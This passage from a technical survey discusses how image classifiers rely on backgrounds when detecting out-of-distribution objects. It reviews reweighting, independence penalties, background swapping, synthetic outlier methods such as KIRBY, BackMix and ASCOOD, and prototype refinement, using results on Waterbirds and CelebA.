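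| The references and the detector are all high | None found for these objects | Test other objects and backgrounds before deployment |

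## Training a classifier that does not rely on the background

If a classifier's confidence depends on the background, its builder can retrain it not to rely on the background. This requires information beyond the images and class labels. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, labelling the images by background would give the same two groups as labelling them by bird, so no method could tell from the data alone which distinction to learn. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) makes the general point that making a classifier robust to a changing link between cue and label requires additional knowledge, such as background labels for the training images.

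### Reweighting the training images

The simplest use of background labels is to give rare combinations of class and background more weight in training. Zhang and Ranganath weight each image with class $y$ and background $z$ by

$$w(y,z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)} ,$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of the class in the whole training set and $p(y \mid z)$ its share among images with the same background. Take 1,000 images at $r = 0.9$, with equally common classes and backgrounds.

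| Group | Images | Share of the class on this background | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |

All four groups now have the same total weight, so a rule based on the background alone is right only half the time.

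The cost is that a few images dominate the training. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360 .$$

An average over the weighted images is about as noisy as an average over 360 equally weighted images. With two balanced classes and backgrounds, the effective share is $4r(1-r)$, which is 84% at $r = 0.7$ and 0% at $r = 1$, where there are no minority images to weight. The original Waterbirds training set also has far more landbirds than waterbirds. Giving its four groups equal total weight makes each of the 56 waterbirds on land count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and reduces the effective sample size from 4,795 to about 650.

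One alternative is to discard majority images until all groups are the same size, which would leave 200 of the 1,000 images in the example. On Waterbirds at $r = 0.9$, Zhang and Ranganath found that this worked about as well for confidence scores as reweighting did, but gave worse distance scores and lower accuracy.

Reweighting can also lose its effect if the network memorises the training set. Once the network correctly classifies the 50 waterbirds on land with near-total confidence, their loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 5 changes little. Zhang and Ranganath also apply the weights to the validation loss, and keep the version of the network with the lowest weighted validation loss. A network that has only memorised its minority training images will do badly on the minority validation images, and the weights increase the effect of those errors on the loss.

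The method comes from NuRD (nuisance-randomized distillation), an algorithm that *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) introduced for classification. Its theory concerns all distributions that differ from the training data only in how often each background appears with each class. If each image clearly shows its background, the ideal classifier for the reweighted data has the best worst-case performance over a sufficiently varied set of these distributions. This guarantee covers birds on any mixture of the familiar backgrounds, but not objects outside the training classes, such as boats.

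Reweighting removes the background's influence on the logits, but it can't make up for weak core features, as the earlier two-feature example shows. The two bird classes had means of (1, 3) and (−1, −3), with the core feature first. If boats on water have a mean of (0, 3) and the same variance as the birds, the ordinary classifier's maximum softmax probability separates birds from boats with an AUROC of 59%. A perfectly reweighted classifier would use only the core feature, but its AUROC would rise only to 64%, because that feature hardly distinguishes boats from birds. If the core means were 3 and −3, the reweighted classifier's AUROC would be 97%.

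### How much reweighting improved confidence scores

On Waterbirds at $r = 0.7$, Zhang and Ranganath's energy score had an AUROC of 82.1% on spurious OOD images after ordinary training and 86.9% after reweighting. They call the gain statistically significant. Each figure averages four runs and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an unpaired t-test gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 10 points for the gain. Pairing the runs by seed might narrow the interval, but this one comparison is weaker evidence than a reader would expect from the word "significant".

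The evidence for reweighting comes more from its results across tasks. It improved detection with the maximum softmax probability on Waterbirds, CelebA and the coloured digits. Zhang and Ranganath repeated the test on three more versions of Waterbirds, generated with different seeds, and reweighting kept its advantage for confidence scores. On the coloured digits, however, the energy score did not improve as the other confidence scores did.

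Accuracy on balanced test data rose most where the shortcut had been strongest. At $r = 0.9$ it rose from 48.9% to 75.9% on the digits, from about 85% to 89% on CelebA, and from 89.4% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. Detection of house numbers did not get worse, and with the Waterbirds networks at $r = 0.9$ its softmax AUROC rose from 91.5% to 96.3%.

### Penalising background information in the features

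Reweighting left the background as easy to predict from the features as before, which is a problem for distance scores. For these, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty to the reweighted classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, I(z;\, \phi(x), y), \qquad I(z;\, \phi(x), y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z \mid \phi(x), y)}{p(z)}\right] .$$

The quantity $I$ is the mutual information between the background and the pair of features and label, averaged over the reweighted data. It is zero if the features and label together reveal nothing about the background. Its maximum for two equally common backgrounds is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A second network, called a critic, estimates $I$ by learning to predict the background from the features and the label. Training takes a lot of computation because the critic has to be updated every time the classifier changes. Detection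 afterwards takes no more computation than with any other classifier.

The penalty includes the label because features can be independent of the background overall and still mix it with the object. In an example by Zhang and Ranganath, the core feature and the background are each a number between 0 and 1, and new objects have a core feature between −1 and 0. A network adds the two numbers and subtracts 1 if the sum exceeds 1. For known objects, the result has the same distribution on every background, so a penalty on the features alone would be zero. But on background 0.8, a known object at 0.5 and a new one at −0.5 both give 0.3. The core feature serves as the label here, and the background can be calculated exactly from it and the result, so the joint penalty rules this network out. In their Waterbirds test, the joint penalty also worked better than a penalty on the features alone.

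The penalty has to use the reweighted data because making the features independent of the background on the original data would remove most of the class signal. Suppose the features are independent of the background at $r = 0.9$. Any classifier that uses them must then predict "waterbird" for the same share $c$ of images on water and on land. The true shares are 90% and 10%, so its error rate is at least $|0.9 - c|$ on water and $|c - 0.1|$ on land. Their average is at least 40% for every $c$, so the classifier can't be more than 60% accurate on the training data. The general limit for balanced data is $1.5 - r$, which falls to chance at $r = 1$. After reweighting, the true share is 50% on both backgrounds, so a classifier that recognises the birds perfectly satisfies the constraint.

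With reweighting and the penalty together, detection using the Mahalanobis distance improved significantly on Waterbirds at both correlation strengths and on CelebA at $r = 0.7$. On CelebA at $r = 0.9$, the results varied too much between runs to show a clear gain.

The coloured digits were the other exception, probably because of how the researchers built the task. The label agrees with the digit in only 75% of images, so each class contains both zeros and ones. Features that describe only the digit form two clusters per class, and the class mean lies between them, where there are few training images. Because the Mahalanobis distance is smallest at the mean, images that fall in this gap are scored as the most familiar. When the features also described the colour, the network could put more of each class into one cluster.

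A classifier trained with the penalty may be a poor choice for confidence scores. With the Waterbirds networks at $r = 0.9$, its softmax AUROC on house numbers was 69.8%, compared with 96.3% for reweighting alone, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 100.0%. At $r = 0.7$, the penalty also lowered balanced accuracy from 92.9% to 88.8%. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that the penalised loss is hard to optimise. They recommend reweighting alone for confidence scores and reweighting plus the penalty for distance scores, so comparing the two kinds of score requires training two networks.

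The penalty also did not remove all the background information. A probe could still predict the background of Waterbirds images with an AUROC of about 74%, down from about 92%. Zhang and Ranganath think removing more of it could improve detection further.

### Using the image border instead of background labels

Many datasets have no background labels. For photographs with the object in the centre, Zhang and Ranganath use the outer border of the image instead, an idea they take from *Nuisances via Negativa*. They cover the centre and train a separate network to predict the class from the border. This network's probability for the correct class replaces $p(y \mid z)$ in the weights. On Waterbirds, detection and balanced accuracy were about as good as with the true background labels, at both $r = 0.7$ and $r = 0.9$.

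These weights can go wrong in three ways. First, the border network may be overconfident. If it gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.01 when the correct value is 0.1, the image's weight is 50 instead of 5. Second, the network may have memorised the images it weights. Its probabilities are then close to 1 for all of them, so every weight is about 0.5 and the result is ordinary training. Builders can prevent this by splitting the images into parts and weighting each part with a network trained on the others. Third, if large birds reach the border, the network can recognise the class from a wing, so the weights also weaken the link between the class and the bird itself.

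Discarding majority images to balance the groups isn't possible here, because no two borders are alike and so the images don't fall into groups. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* describes this kind of subsampling as ineffective for high-dimensional cues.

The border works as a stand-in only if the builder already suspects that the classifier relies on the background. For other suspected shortcuts, Zhang and Ranganath suggest different stand-ins, such as an image with shuffled pixels when the classifier may be relying on overall colour or brightness.

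### Why domain-generalisation methods brought little

Domain generalisation methods use training data from several known environments and aim to produce a classifier that also works in new ones. Ming and colleagues had background labels for their images, so they tested whether such methods improve OOD detection. The table gives the energy score's AUROC on spurious OOD images, in percent, with the standard deviation over four runs.

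| Training method | What it adds to ordinary training | Waterbirds, $r = 0.7$ | CelebA, $r \approx 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 81.0 ± 4.5 | 82.0 ± 2.6 |
| IRM | requires features for which one final classifier is optimal in every environment | 81.3 ± 5.2 | 82.7 ± 3.3 |
| Group DRO | minimises the loss of the worst group | 82.9 ± 4.6 | 83.4 ± 3.1 |
| REx | penalises differences in loss between environments | 81.3 ± 5.0 | 81.9 ± 3.2 |
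| DANN | removes information about the environment from the features | 81.1 ± 6.2 | 82.3 ± 9.9 |
| CDANN | does the same within each class | 82.1 ± 3.5 | 82.9 ± 4.6 |

No method gained more than 2 points. Ming and colleagues regard this as support for their theorem about shortcuts that survive training in several environments, but background and class are linked differently in the theorem than in these experiments.

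Zhang and Ranganath offer a more specific explanation. If each environment is a single background, the methods compare birds on water with birds on land, which leaves the link between background and class unchanged. Consider a classifier that uses only the background and, at $r = 0.9$, gives "waterbird" a probability of 90% on water and 10% on land. Its average loss is 0.325 in both environments, so REx has no difference to penalise. Its probabilities are also correct on average in each environment, so the practical version of IRM, which checks whether rescaling the logits would lower the loss, adds no penalty either. A well-trained ordinary classifier that uses both the bird and the background also avoids both penalties. IRM and REx need environments in which the link differs, such as one region where 90% of waterbirds are on water and another where 60% are.

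DANN has the opposite fault. With backgrounds as environments, it demands independence on the original data, which limits accuracy as calculated above.

Why group DRO helped only a little depends on how its groups were defined, which is unresolved. Ming and colleagues describe four groups, one for each combination of class and background, so waterbirds on land form their own group. Zhang and Ranganath argue that the software library used for most of these methods requires every class to be present in each environment, so the groups must have been the two backgrounds. If they are right, Ming and colleagues didn't test group DRO in its usual form. Otherwise, the small gain needs another explanation, and Zhang and Ranganath suggest that group DRO stops improving the other groups once the worst group's loss can't fall any further, so many known images get less confident outputs than they could.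 Running both versions on the same data would settle the matter.

CDANN fits the explanation least well. It allows features to carry the class signal, and Zhang and Ranganath show that its constraint implies the same joint independence that their own penalty requires. They recommend that penalty only for distance scores, but Ming and colleagues evaluated CDANN with the energy score. CDANN has not been tested with the Mahalanobis distance, where it should help according to Zhang and Ranganath's argument.

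The evidence that reweighting beats these methods is also limited. Group DRO's 82.9% and reweighting's 86.9% come from different papers, and the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The two papers also used different validation procedures. Ming and colleagues drew their validation images at random from the training set, so background and class were correlated in those images too, while Zhang and Ranganath reweighted theirs. Choosing settings on correlated data can favour a network that uses the background, whatever the training method.

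### Swapping backgrounds during training

Reweighting needs some training images that show birds on the "wrong" background. If there are none, a developer can make them by cutting out the birds and pasting them onto other scenes. Roder and Schweighofer automated this in June 2026 with a method called AutoBackSwap.

1. A person marks the object on a few hundred images, using a coarse grid of 16 by 16 patches. For Waterbirds, one annotator marked 287 images in just over four hours.
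2. A small network learns from these marks to separate object and background in the remaining training images. It uses two thresholds. The cut-out contains only patches that almost certainly show the object, while the background excludes every patch that might.
3. A generative network fills the hole that the object leaves in each background.
4. During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts each object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. The classifier trains on these composites with the object's label.

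The method needs no background labels. Roder and Schweighofer choose a class at random and take a background from one of its images. Drawing from all backgrounds at random gave almost the same results, because either way the choice doesn't depend on the pasted object.

The table shows percent accuracy on Waterbirds for ResNet-50, with five runs per method. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network normally, then retrains only its final layer on data in which all groups are the same size. Chang and colleagues' method also generates images from cut-outs, but uses exact outlines of every training object.

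| Training method | Worst group, with minority images | All images, with minority images | Worst group, without minority images | All images, without minority images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

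Without minority images, group DRO and DFR do worse than ordinary training, since they have no images that contradict the shortcut. AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy drops by less than one point. With a vision transformer in place of ResNet-50, its worst-group accuracy was 89.8% without minority images, while the next-best method reached 45.5%.

The setting without minority images is somewhat easier than it sounds, because Roder and Schweighofer tuned all methods on training data that included the minority groups, then kept the same settings after removing them. They also used accuracy on a validation set to decide when to stop training. Someone building a classifier from data with no minority images can't tune it this way.

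AutoBackSwap's gains varied on other datasets. On synthetic photographs of four dog breeds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 50.7% to 78.0% in one setting but did not improve it in another, where ordinary training already reached 89.1%. On synthetic photographs of vehicles, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%, and to 90.1% with more exact outlines.

How the bird is marked matters more than how the gap it leaves is filled. Filling the gap with the average colour of the background instead of using a generative network lowered worst-group accuracy by only a few points. Marks that included some background around the bird also did little harm. But accuracy fell sharply when the marks covered only patches completely filled by the bird, because parts of the bird then stay in the background image. A landbird pasted onto such an image gets the label "landbird" even though parts of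 a waterbird are still visible.

Roder and Schweighofer tested only classification, not OOD detection, so it is unknown how well the resulting networks would detect a boat on a lake. They mention a related method, BackMix by Wang and colleagues (2025), that was designed to recognise unknown classes. It uses the classifier's activations to estimate where the object is, then pastes patches of other backgrounds around it.

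Swapping backgrounds may have similar effects to reweighting, since both break the link between background and class. Confidence scores should improve if the core features are strong enough. Distance scores may not, because nothing in the training makes the network discard information about the background. Distance scores also depend on which images are used to compute the class means or serve as stored neighbours. With the original images, the waterbird mean would still be close to the features of water backgrounds. Swapped images would balance the backgrounds, but the detector might then treat pasted edges as normal. A fair test should therefore include unedited photographs of known objects.

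DFR leaves the features $\phi(x)$ unchanged, so it does not affect distance scores. It can improve only confidence scores.

Some methods try to work without outlines or background labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, look for the regions of an image whose removal moves the prediction towards a competing class. They blur or fill these regions and train the network on the altered image with its original label, so that it learns to use the remaining evidence. Accuracy improved on ImageNet and on unusual depictions of its classes, but these tests, too, measure classification rather than out-of-distribution detection. The method could also make the network rely more on a familiar background. If the network relies on a gull's beak, hiding the beak may teach it to use the water. The procedure can't distinguish a useful cue from a shortcut without information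 about which region is the object.

### What each method requires and how to tell that it failed

A builder can rule out some methods before training by checking what information is available.

| Method | What the builder must have | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by group | Background labels and some images of every combination | Minority accuracy is high in training but low on held-out images |
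| Reweighting by border | Objects that don't reach the border | A few weights are enormous, or all are nearly equal |
| Independence penalty | The same as for reweighting | A new probe still predicts the background within one class, or accuracy drops |
| IRM and REx | Environments in which background and class go together to different degrees | The background gap is as large as after ordinary training |
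| Group DRO | Labels for class and background together | The worst group is no more accurate than after ordinary training |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough outlines on a few hundred images, and a cue that lies outside the object | Parts of objects remain in the backgrounds, or accuracy is much lower on untouched photographs |

The independence penalty has to be checked with a new probe, because the critic's own estimate can be close to zero even when information about the background remains. The critic may be too weak to find that information, or the classifier may have learned to encode it in a way that this critic can't detect.

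An improvement in these checks doesn't show that the detector works. The penalty, for instance, reduced the information about the background in the features, but the softmax score got much worse on house numbers. To measure the effect on detection directly, a builder can run the paired test (new objects on neutral and familiar backgrounds) before and after retraining.

### When retraining is worth the effort

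Retraining should be compared with using a pre-trained network unchanged. Zohrabi and colleagues reached an AUROC of 98.6% on Waterbirds with a frozen ResNet-50 and nearest neighbours, at the stronger correlation of $r = 0.9$. The 86.9% for reweighting came from a fine-tuned ResNet-18 and a different score, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of retraining. But fine-tuning made detection worse in Zohrabi and colleagues' comparison, and reweighting may recover only part of that loss.

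A frozen network is therefore still the better first attempt for everyday objects. Retraining is more useful when the system has to use the classifier's own confidence. It is also worth doing to improve the labels, since a waterbird on land needs the right label whether or not the detector accepts it. No published comparison has yet fine-tuned one network in three ways (ordinary training, reweighting and background swapping) and tested each version against the frozen original on the same spurious OOD images.

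## Training with artificial outliers made from backgrounds

Reweighting and background swapping change how training uses images of known classes. Developers can also add training images that contain no object from those classes. For example, a program can remove a bird from a training photograph but keep the lake in the background. The result is an artificial outlier, an example that the network should not assign to any class. This method needs no background labels or outside images, but the program must first locate the bird.

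A common training loss adds a term for the outliers, written $\tilde x$, to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{C} \sum_{c} \log p(c \mid \tilde x) .$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when every class gets the same probability. Training this way with a separate collection of images is called outlier exposure.

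In the earlier two-feature example, an empty lake has the features (0, 3), and the classifier's log-odds for "waterbird" are 18. The outlier term for this image is about 9 (with $\lambda = 1$), while the loss for a typical bird is close to zero. A linear classifier can be unsure about both an empty lake and an empty forest only if it gives the background no weight. This is true even if every waterbird in the training set is on water, where reweighting has no minority images to use.

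### KIRBY: erasing the object and filling the hole

In *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023) noticed that a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled pictures of the sea "ship" with an average confidence of about 60%. The ideal would be 10%, since there are ten classes. Their method, KIRBY, makes similar pictures from the training images.

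1. A trained classifier produces an activation map, a heat map of the regions that support the image's class.
2. The program erases every region where the map, scaled from 0 to 1, reaches 0.3.
3. An inpainting algorithm fills the hole by continuing the colours at its edge.
4. A small rejection network learns to tell the features of the original images from those of the edited ones. The classifier stays frozen, so its labels don't change.
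5. Half of the time, training uses an enlarged patch from far outside the filled area instead of the whole edited image.

The rejection network, like the reference classifiers used earlier for diagnosis, can only use differences that the frozen features already contain, but it learns these differences from artificial outliers.

KIRBY's average AUROC over six OOD sets was 97.8% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and 93.1% with CIFAR-100, compared with 92.2% and 79.0% for the energy score. The scene photographs from Places come closest to a test with familiar backgrounds. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, KIRBY's AUROC on these photographs was 78.9%, compared with 72.3% for the energy score, but KIRBY still accepted 73% of them as known data. Kim and colleagues did not test KIRBY on Waterbirds, so its performance under a controlled background correlation is unknown.

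The table shows what each step contributes, measured by average AUROC in percent for a version of KIRBY that treats outliers as an extra class. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs, also in ten classes.

| How the outliers were made | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a random region covering 25 to 50% of the image | 95.2 | 83.4 |
| Erase the region marked by the activation map | 95.3 | 84.3 |
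| Also fill the hole | 96.3 | 87.8 |
| Also use enlarged patches | 97.0 | 89.5 |

Finding the object added less than one point. The rejection network may have learned to recognise the hole itself, in which case the hole's position would hardly matter. There is no result for filled holes in random places, so it is unclear how much finding the object contributes to the complete method.

### BackMix: pasting backgrounds without calling them outliers

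*BackMix* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) also takes backgrounds from training images but doesn't label them as outliers. For each training image, it picks a second image and blanks out the 25% of pixels that most support that image's class. It finds these pixels with activation maps from the network being trained, so the maps start out poor and improve as the network learns. It then copies a square from the second image, half its width and height, and pastes it at a random position in the first. The mixed image keeps the first image's label.

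This can still make the network less confident about empty scenes, because many image networks compute $\phi(x)$ by averaging features over all positions. If the object covers a share $a$ of the image,

$$\phi(x) = a\,\phi_{\text{object}} + (1-a)\,\phi_{\text{background}} .$$

When the background is unrelated to the label, its features only interfere with classification. Training can reduce this interference by shrinking the background features towards zero, or by moving them into directions separate from those of the object features. An empty scene then has a short feature vector and should get a low confidence score.

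To check this, Wang and colleagues attached an unrelated picture to every CIFAR-10 training image and kept the original label. The AUROC on scenes from LSUN rose from 89.5% to 98.7%, about the same as with outlier exposure. When they used only the length of the feature vector as the score, the AUROC rose from 66.5% to 98.9%, which fits the explanation well.

The gains on Waterbirds were much smaller. The table shows results in percent on empty land and water scenes, first for ordinary training and then for BackMix.

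| Correlation | FPR95, softmax | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.5$ | 55.7 → 55.3 | 90.2 → 90.8 | 86.3 → 87.0 |
| $r = 0.7$ | 73.0 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 85.1 | 82.9 → 83.6 |
| $r = 0.9$ | 86.1 → 81.5 | 74.4 → 80.3 | 76.3 → 80.5 |

The improvement grows with the correlation, as expected if BackMix weakens the link between bird and background. But at $r = 0.9$ the softmax detector still accepts four out of five empty scenes. The results don't include standard deviations, and the 4.6-point drop could be due to chance, given how much FPR95 varied between runs in Ming and colleagues' experiments.

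Wang and colleagues also ran a test with real unfamiliar objects, such as sheep and cats, using COCO photographs with exact object outlines. They trained one network on known objects pasted onto random backgrounds and another on unedited photographs. On unedited test images, pasting raised the AUROC only from 67.2% to 69.5% and lowered accuracy on known classes from 80.1% to 76.4%.

When only the known test objects had their backgrounds replaced, training with swapped backgrounds raised the AUROC from 59.0% to 83.6%. This larger gain is hard to interpret, because a network trained on pasted objects may treat a pasted edge as a sign of a known class. When both known and new objects were on plain grey, so that edges could not distinguish them, the AUROC rose from 64.7% to 81.0%. This is better evidence that background swapping improved what the network learned about the objects, although the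 ordinary network was at a disadvantage because it had not trained on such backgrounds.

### ASCOOD: scrambling the object with the gradient

In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, Regmi changes the object's pixels instead of removing them. His method, ASCOOD, computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to every pixel value. For Waterbirds, it keeps the largest 10% of the gradient's values, sets the rest to zero, and adds a large multiple of the result to the image:

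$$\tilde x = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{top}} .$$

A small step in this direction makes the network more confident in the correct class. A large step also scrambles the bird, so the outlier can keep a high "waterbird" logit without showing a recognisable waterbird. Training then lowers the network's confidence on an image that it would otherwise accept. On Waterbirds, the step size $\alpha$ shrinks from 300 to 30 during training, because the early gradients are unreliable and large steps make up for this.

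Such outliers can overwhelm the ordinary loss. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 99% for both a bird and its scrambled version, then with the loss at the start of this section and $\lambda = 1$, the gradient at that class's logit is −0.01 for the bird and +0.49 for the outlier. Regmi uses the outlier gradient in his argument, but the loss formula he gives is a different divergence, whose gradient here would be 0.045. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which one the code uses. To limit overconfidence, he also standardises each feature vector, which gives them all the same length.

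Regmi compared several ways of making outliers on Waterbirds with a correlation of about 0.9. The spurious OOD images were again empty scenes.

| Training | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the softmax score | 60.4 | 77.2 |
| Outlier exposure with photographs of cars | 33.3 | 92.6 |
| ASCOOD, all pixels shuffled | 45.2 | 89.3 |
| ASCOOD, a random 5% of pixels shuffled | 19.5 | 96.5 |
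| ASCOOD, the 5% with the largest gradients shuffled | 13.2 | 97.4 |
| ASCOOD, gradient added | 11.4 | 97.5 |

Keeping the background matters, since shuffling all the pixels worked much worse than shuffling a few. Shuffling a random 5% of an image's pixels adds speckles but leaves most birds easy to recognise. Even so, training the network to give low-confidence predictions on these images improved the detection of empty lakes almost as much as scrambling the bird did. This result is harder to explain, but part of the gain may come from something other than the missing bird, such as the standardised features.

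The choice of OOD score could also explain part of the difference. ASCOOD's Waterbirds results use ODIN with settings tuned on validation OOD images, whereas the ordinary network in the table uses softmax. ODIN is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because it barely improved on softmax for ordinary networks in the BackMix experiments.

On CelebA, ASCOOD accepted 42.6% of the bald men and had an AUROC of 86.5% when its outliers were made by adding random noise to images. When the outliers were made with gradients, it accepted 46.6% and had an AUROC of 84.1%. The best competing method had an AUROC of 85.4%, so the gradient step has no clear advantage on this task.

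ASCOOD barely changed average accuracy on Waterbirds (93.6%, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training). The comparison covers more than 30 methods but omits the plain nearest-neighbour score. With a frozen network, that score did even better in Zohrabi and colleagues' benchmark, though on a different version of Waterbirds, so it is worth trying before training ASCOOD.

The BackMix and ASCOOD results are not directly comparable either. After ordinary training at similar correlations, the softmax detector accepted 86% of the empty scenes in one paper and 60% in the other.

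### Training CLIP's class descriptions on backgrounds

CLIP can be adapted by training only its prompts, the vectors that stand in for a written description such as "a photo of a waterbird", while both networks stay unchanged. *Overcoming Shortcut Problem in VLM for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu, Xiang and Liang, 2025) introduces OSPCoOp, a method that trains prompts using background images. OSPCoOp divides each training image into regions that are relevant or irrelevant to the class, and generates additional training samples from the irrelevant regions. It also uses the region masks to regularise training.

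An invented example with two directions, bird and water, shows how this could help. Suppose the description "waterbird" has the vector (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity is 0.80 to an empty lake at (0, 1) and 0.99 to a waterbird on a lake at (0.71, 0.71). If training moves the description to (0.95, 0.31), the similarities become 0.31 and 0.89, and the gap between them triples. Prompt training doesn't move the image vectors, so it doesn't change a distance score computed from them.

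Xu and colleagues report better results than existing methods with few training images, even with one per class. They also built a test set called ImageNet-Bg from 48,285 ImageNet validation images with the known objects removed. It has two weaknesses as a test of boats on lakes. It is meant to contain only backgrounds, with no new objects. Xu and colleagues also made it with a removal formula from their own paper, so a detector trained on images made with the same formula might recognise traces of the editing. Results on unedited photographs would rule that out.

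### When the classifier marks the lake instead of the bird

KIRBY, BackMix and ASCOOD all use a classifier to find the object, but that classifier may rely on the background. In the two-feature example, the gradient of the log-odds is 2 for the core feature (the bird) and 6 for the background (the water). A method that disturbs the feature with the largest gradient would scramble the water, keep the bird, and teach the network to be unsure about birds.

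Editing images according to the classifier's own map adds no information about whether "waterbird" means the bird or the water, so these methods work only if the network already tends to mark the bird. Pre-training can create that tendency for everyday objects, and ASCOOD starts from a network pre-trained on ImageNet for Waterbirds. For other objects, hand-drawn marks like those in Roder and Schweighofer's background-swapping method are a safer way to identify the object.

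Kim and colleagues found that a map method's published accuracy at locating objects did not predict how well KIRBY worked with it. The layer the map came from mattered more. Maps from early layers mostly highlight edges and textures, so erasing the regions they mark can leave much of the object in place.

### Empty scenes as stand-ins for new objects

A network can satisfy the outlier loss without learning what a bird looks like. It could learn to give uncertain predictions for empty scenes and to label any scene containing an object by its background. On the Waterbirds training set, this rule would handle every empty scene and most birds correctly, but it would label a boat on a lake "waterbird".

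KIRBY is the most exposed to this problem, because its outliers are meant to contain no object. ASCOOD's outliers still have something in the bird's place, so they are harder to tell from real birds by the presence of an object alone. Some evidence suggests that ASCOOD also helps with new objects. Regmi held out 10 of 100 aircraft types and 46 of 196 car models. ASCOOD's AUROC was 89.8% on the held-out aircraft, about 3 points above the best competing method, and 91.9% on the held-out cars, about 2 points above. The held-out aircraft probably appear in much the same surroundings as the known ones, but these tests don't control the background or link it to the class.

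### Leftover parts, editing traces and small objects

An activation map tends to mark the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head, and may miss a wing or a reflection in the water. The missed part stays in the edited image, so the network learns that a wing on a lake indicates an outlier. Suppose a rejection network trains on equal numbers of original and edited images, and a wing is the only visible part of the bird in 2% of the originals and 20% of the edited images. If nothing else distinguishes them, the best estimate that such an image is an original is 2/(2 + 20), or 9%. The detector will probably reject birds half hidden in reeds. In BackMix, a leftover part of one bird can instead end up in an image with another bird's label.

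Inpainting can create a new shortcut. If every outlier has a smooth patch in the middle, the network can learn to detect the patch rather than the absence of a bird. It would then accept unedited photographs of boats as known images, because they have no such patch. KIRBY counters this with enlarged patches of background that contain no inpainting. But enlargement also blurs an image, and the known images aren't enlarged, so the blur could become another shortcut. KIRBY performs well on unedited OOD photographs, so it doesn't depend on editing traces alone.

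Shrinking the background features can also make a detector reject small objects. If $\phi_{\text{background}}$ is zero in the averaging formula, the feature vector of a known object is proportional to the share $a$ of the image that it covers. Ignoring the offsets, a bird that would produce a logit difference of 20 if it filled the frame produces a difference of 10 at half the frame, which gives a softmax probability above 99.99%. The difference falls to 2 at a tenth of the frame, for a probability of 88%, and to 1 at a twentieth, for 73%. The classifier labels the bird correctly at every size, so accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, but a threshold set on larger birds would reject the small one.

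Real networks can partly compensate if they train on small objects, and each position's features usually depend partly on its surroundings. ASCOOD's standardisation would cancel the effect in this idealised case because it gives every feature vector the same length. But if some background features remain, standardisation enlarges them along with the bird's features.

The table gives a test for each fault and the closest evidence in the papers on KIRBY, BackMix and ASCOOD.

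| Possible fault | Test that would reveal it | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The map marks the background | Measure how much of the edited area lies inside the birds' true outlines, at several values of $r$ | Example images, but no measurement |
| Parts of the object remain in the outliers | Ask people to identify the class from the edited images, then test the detector on partly hidden known objects | Example images; Kim and colleagues also varied the erasing threshold |
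| The network detects editing traces | Inpaint a patch of background in images of known objects and check whether the detector starts to reject them | Tests on unedited OOD images, but not this one |
| Small known objects look empty | Paste the same bird at several sizes and compare how often the detector accepts it | No results by object size |
| The network only detects that a scene is empty | Place unfamiliar objects on familiar and neutral backgrounds | COCO objects for background swapping, held-out aircraft and cars for ASCOOD; neither varies the background behind the new objects |

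## Changing the score to discount or separate the background

A builder who can't retrain the network can still change how the detector turns features into a score. The detector can compare each image with known images on a similar background, ignore the directions in feature space that describe the background, or score parts of the object without their surroundings. Some researchers argue instead that the background is useful evidence and score it separately, although their method needs extra training.

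### A separate mean for each group

In a training set where most waterbirds are on water, the class's mean feature vector lies close to the features of water scenes. A waterbird on land is far from this mean, so a distance threshold loose enough to accept it also accepts many unfamiliar objects on water. Zohrabi and colleagues address this with SPROD (spurious-aware prototype refinement), which gives such minority images their own mean. SPROD needs class labels but no background labels.

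1. SPROD scales the feature vector of every training image to length one and averages the scaled vectors of each class.
2. It assigns every training image to the nearest class mean. Within each class, it then averages the correctly assigned images, and separately averages the images that went to each wrong class.
3. It moves every image to the nearest of its own class's new means, then recomputes the means.

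SPROD scores a new image by its negative distance to the nearest mean of any class. It assumes that training images nearer to a wrong class are there because they share a background with it, as a waterbird in a forest does with landbirds.

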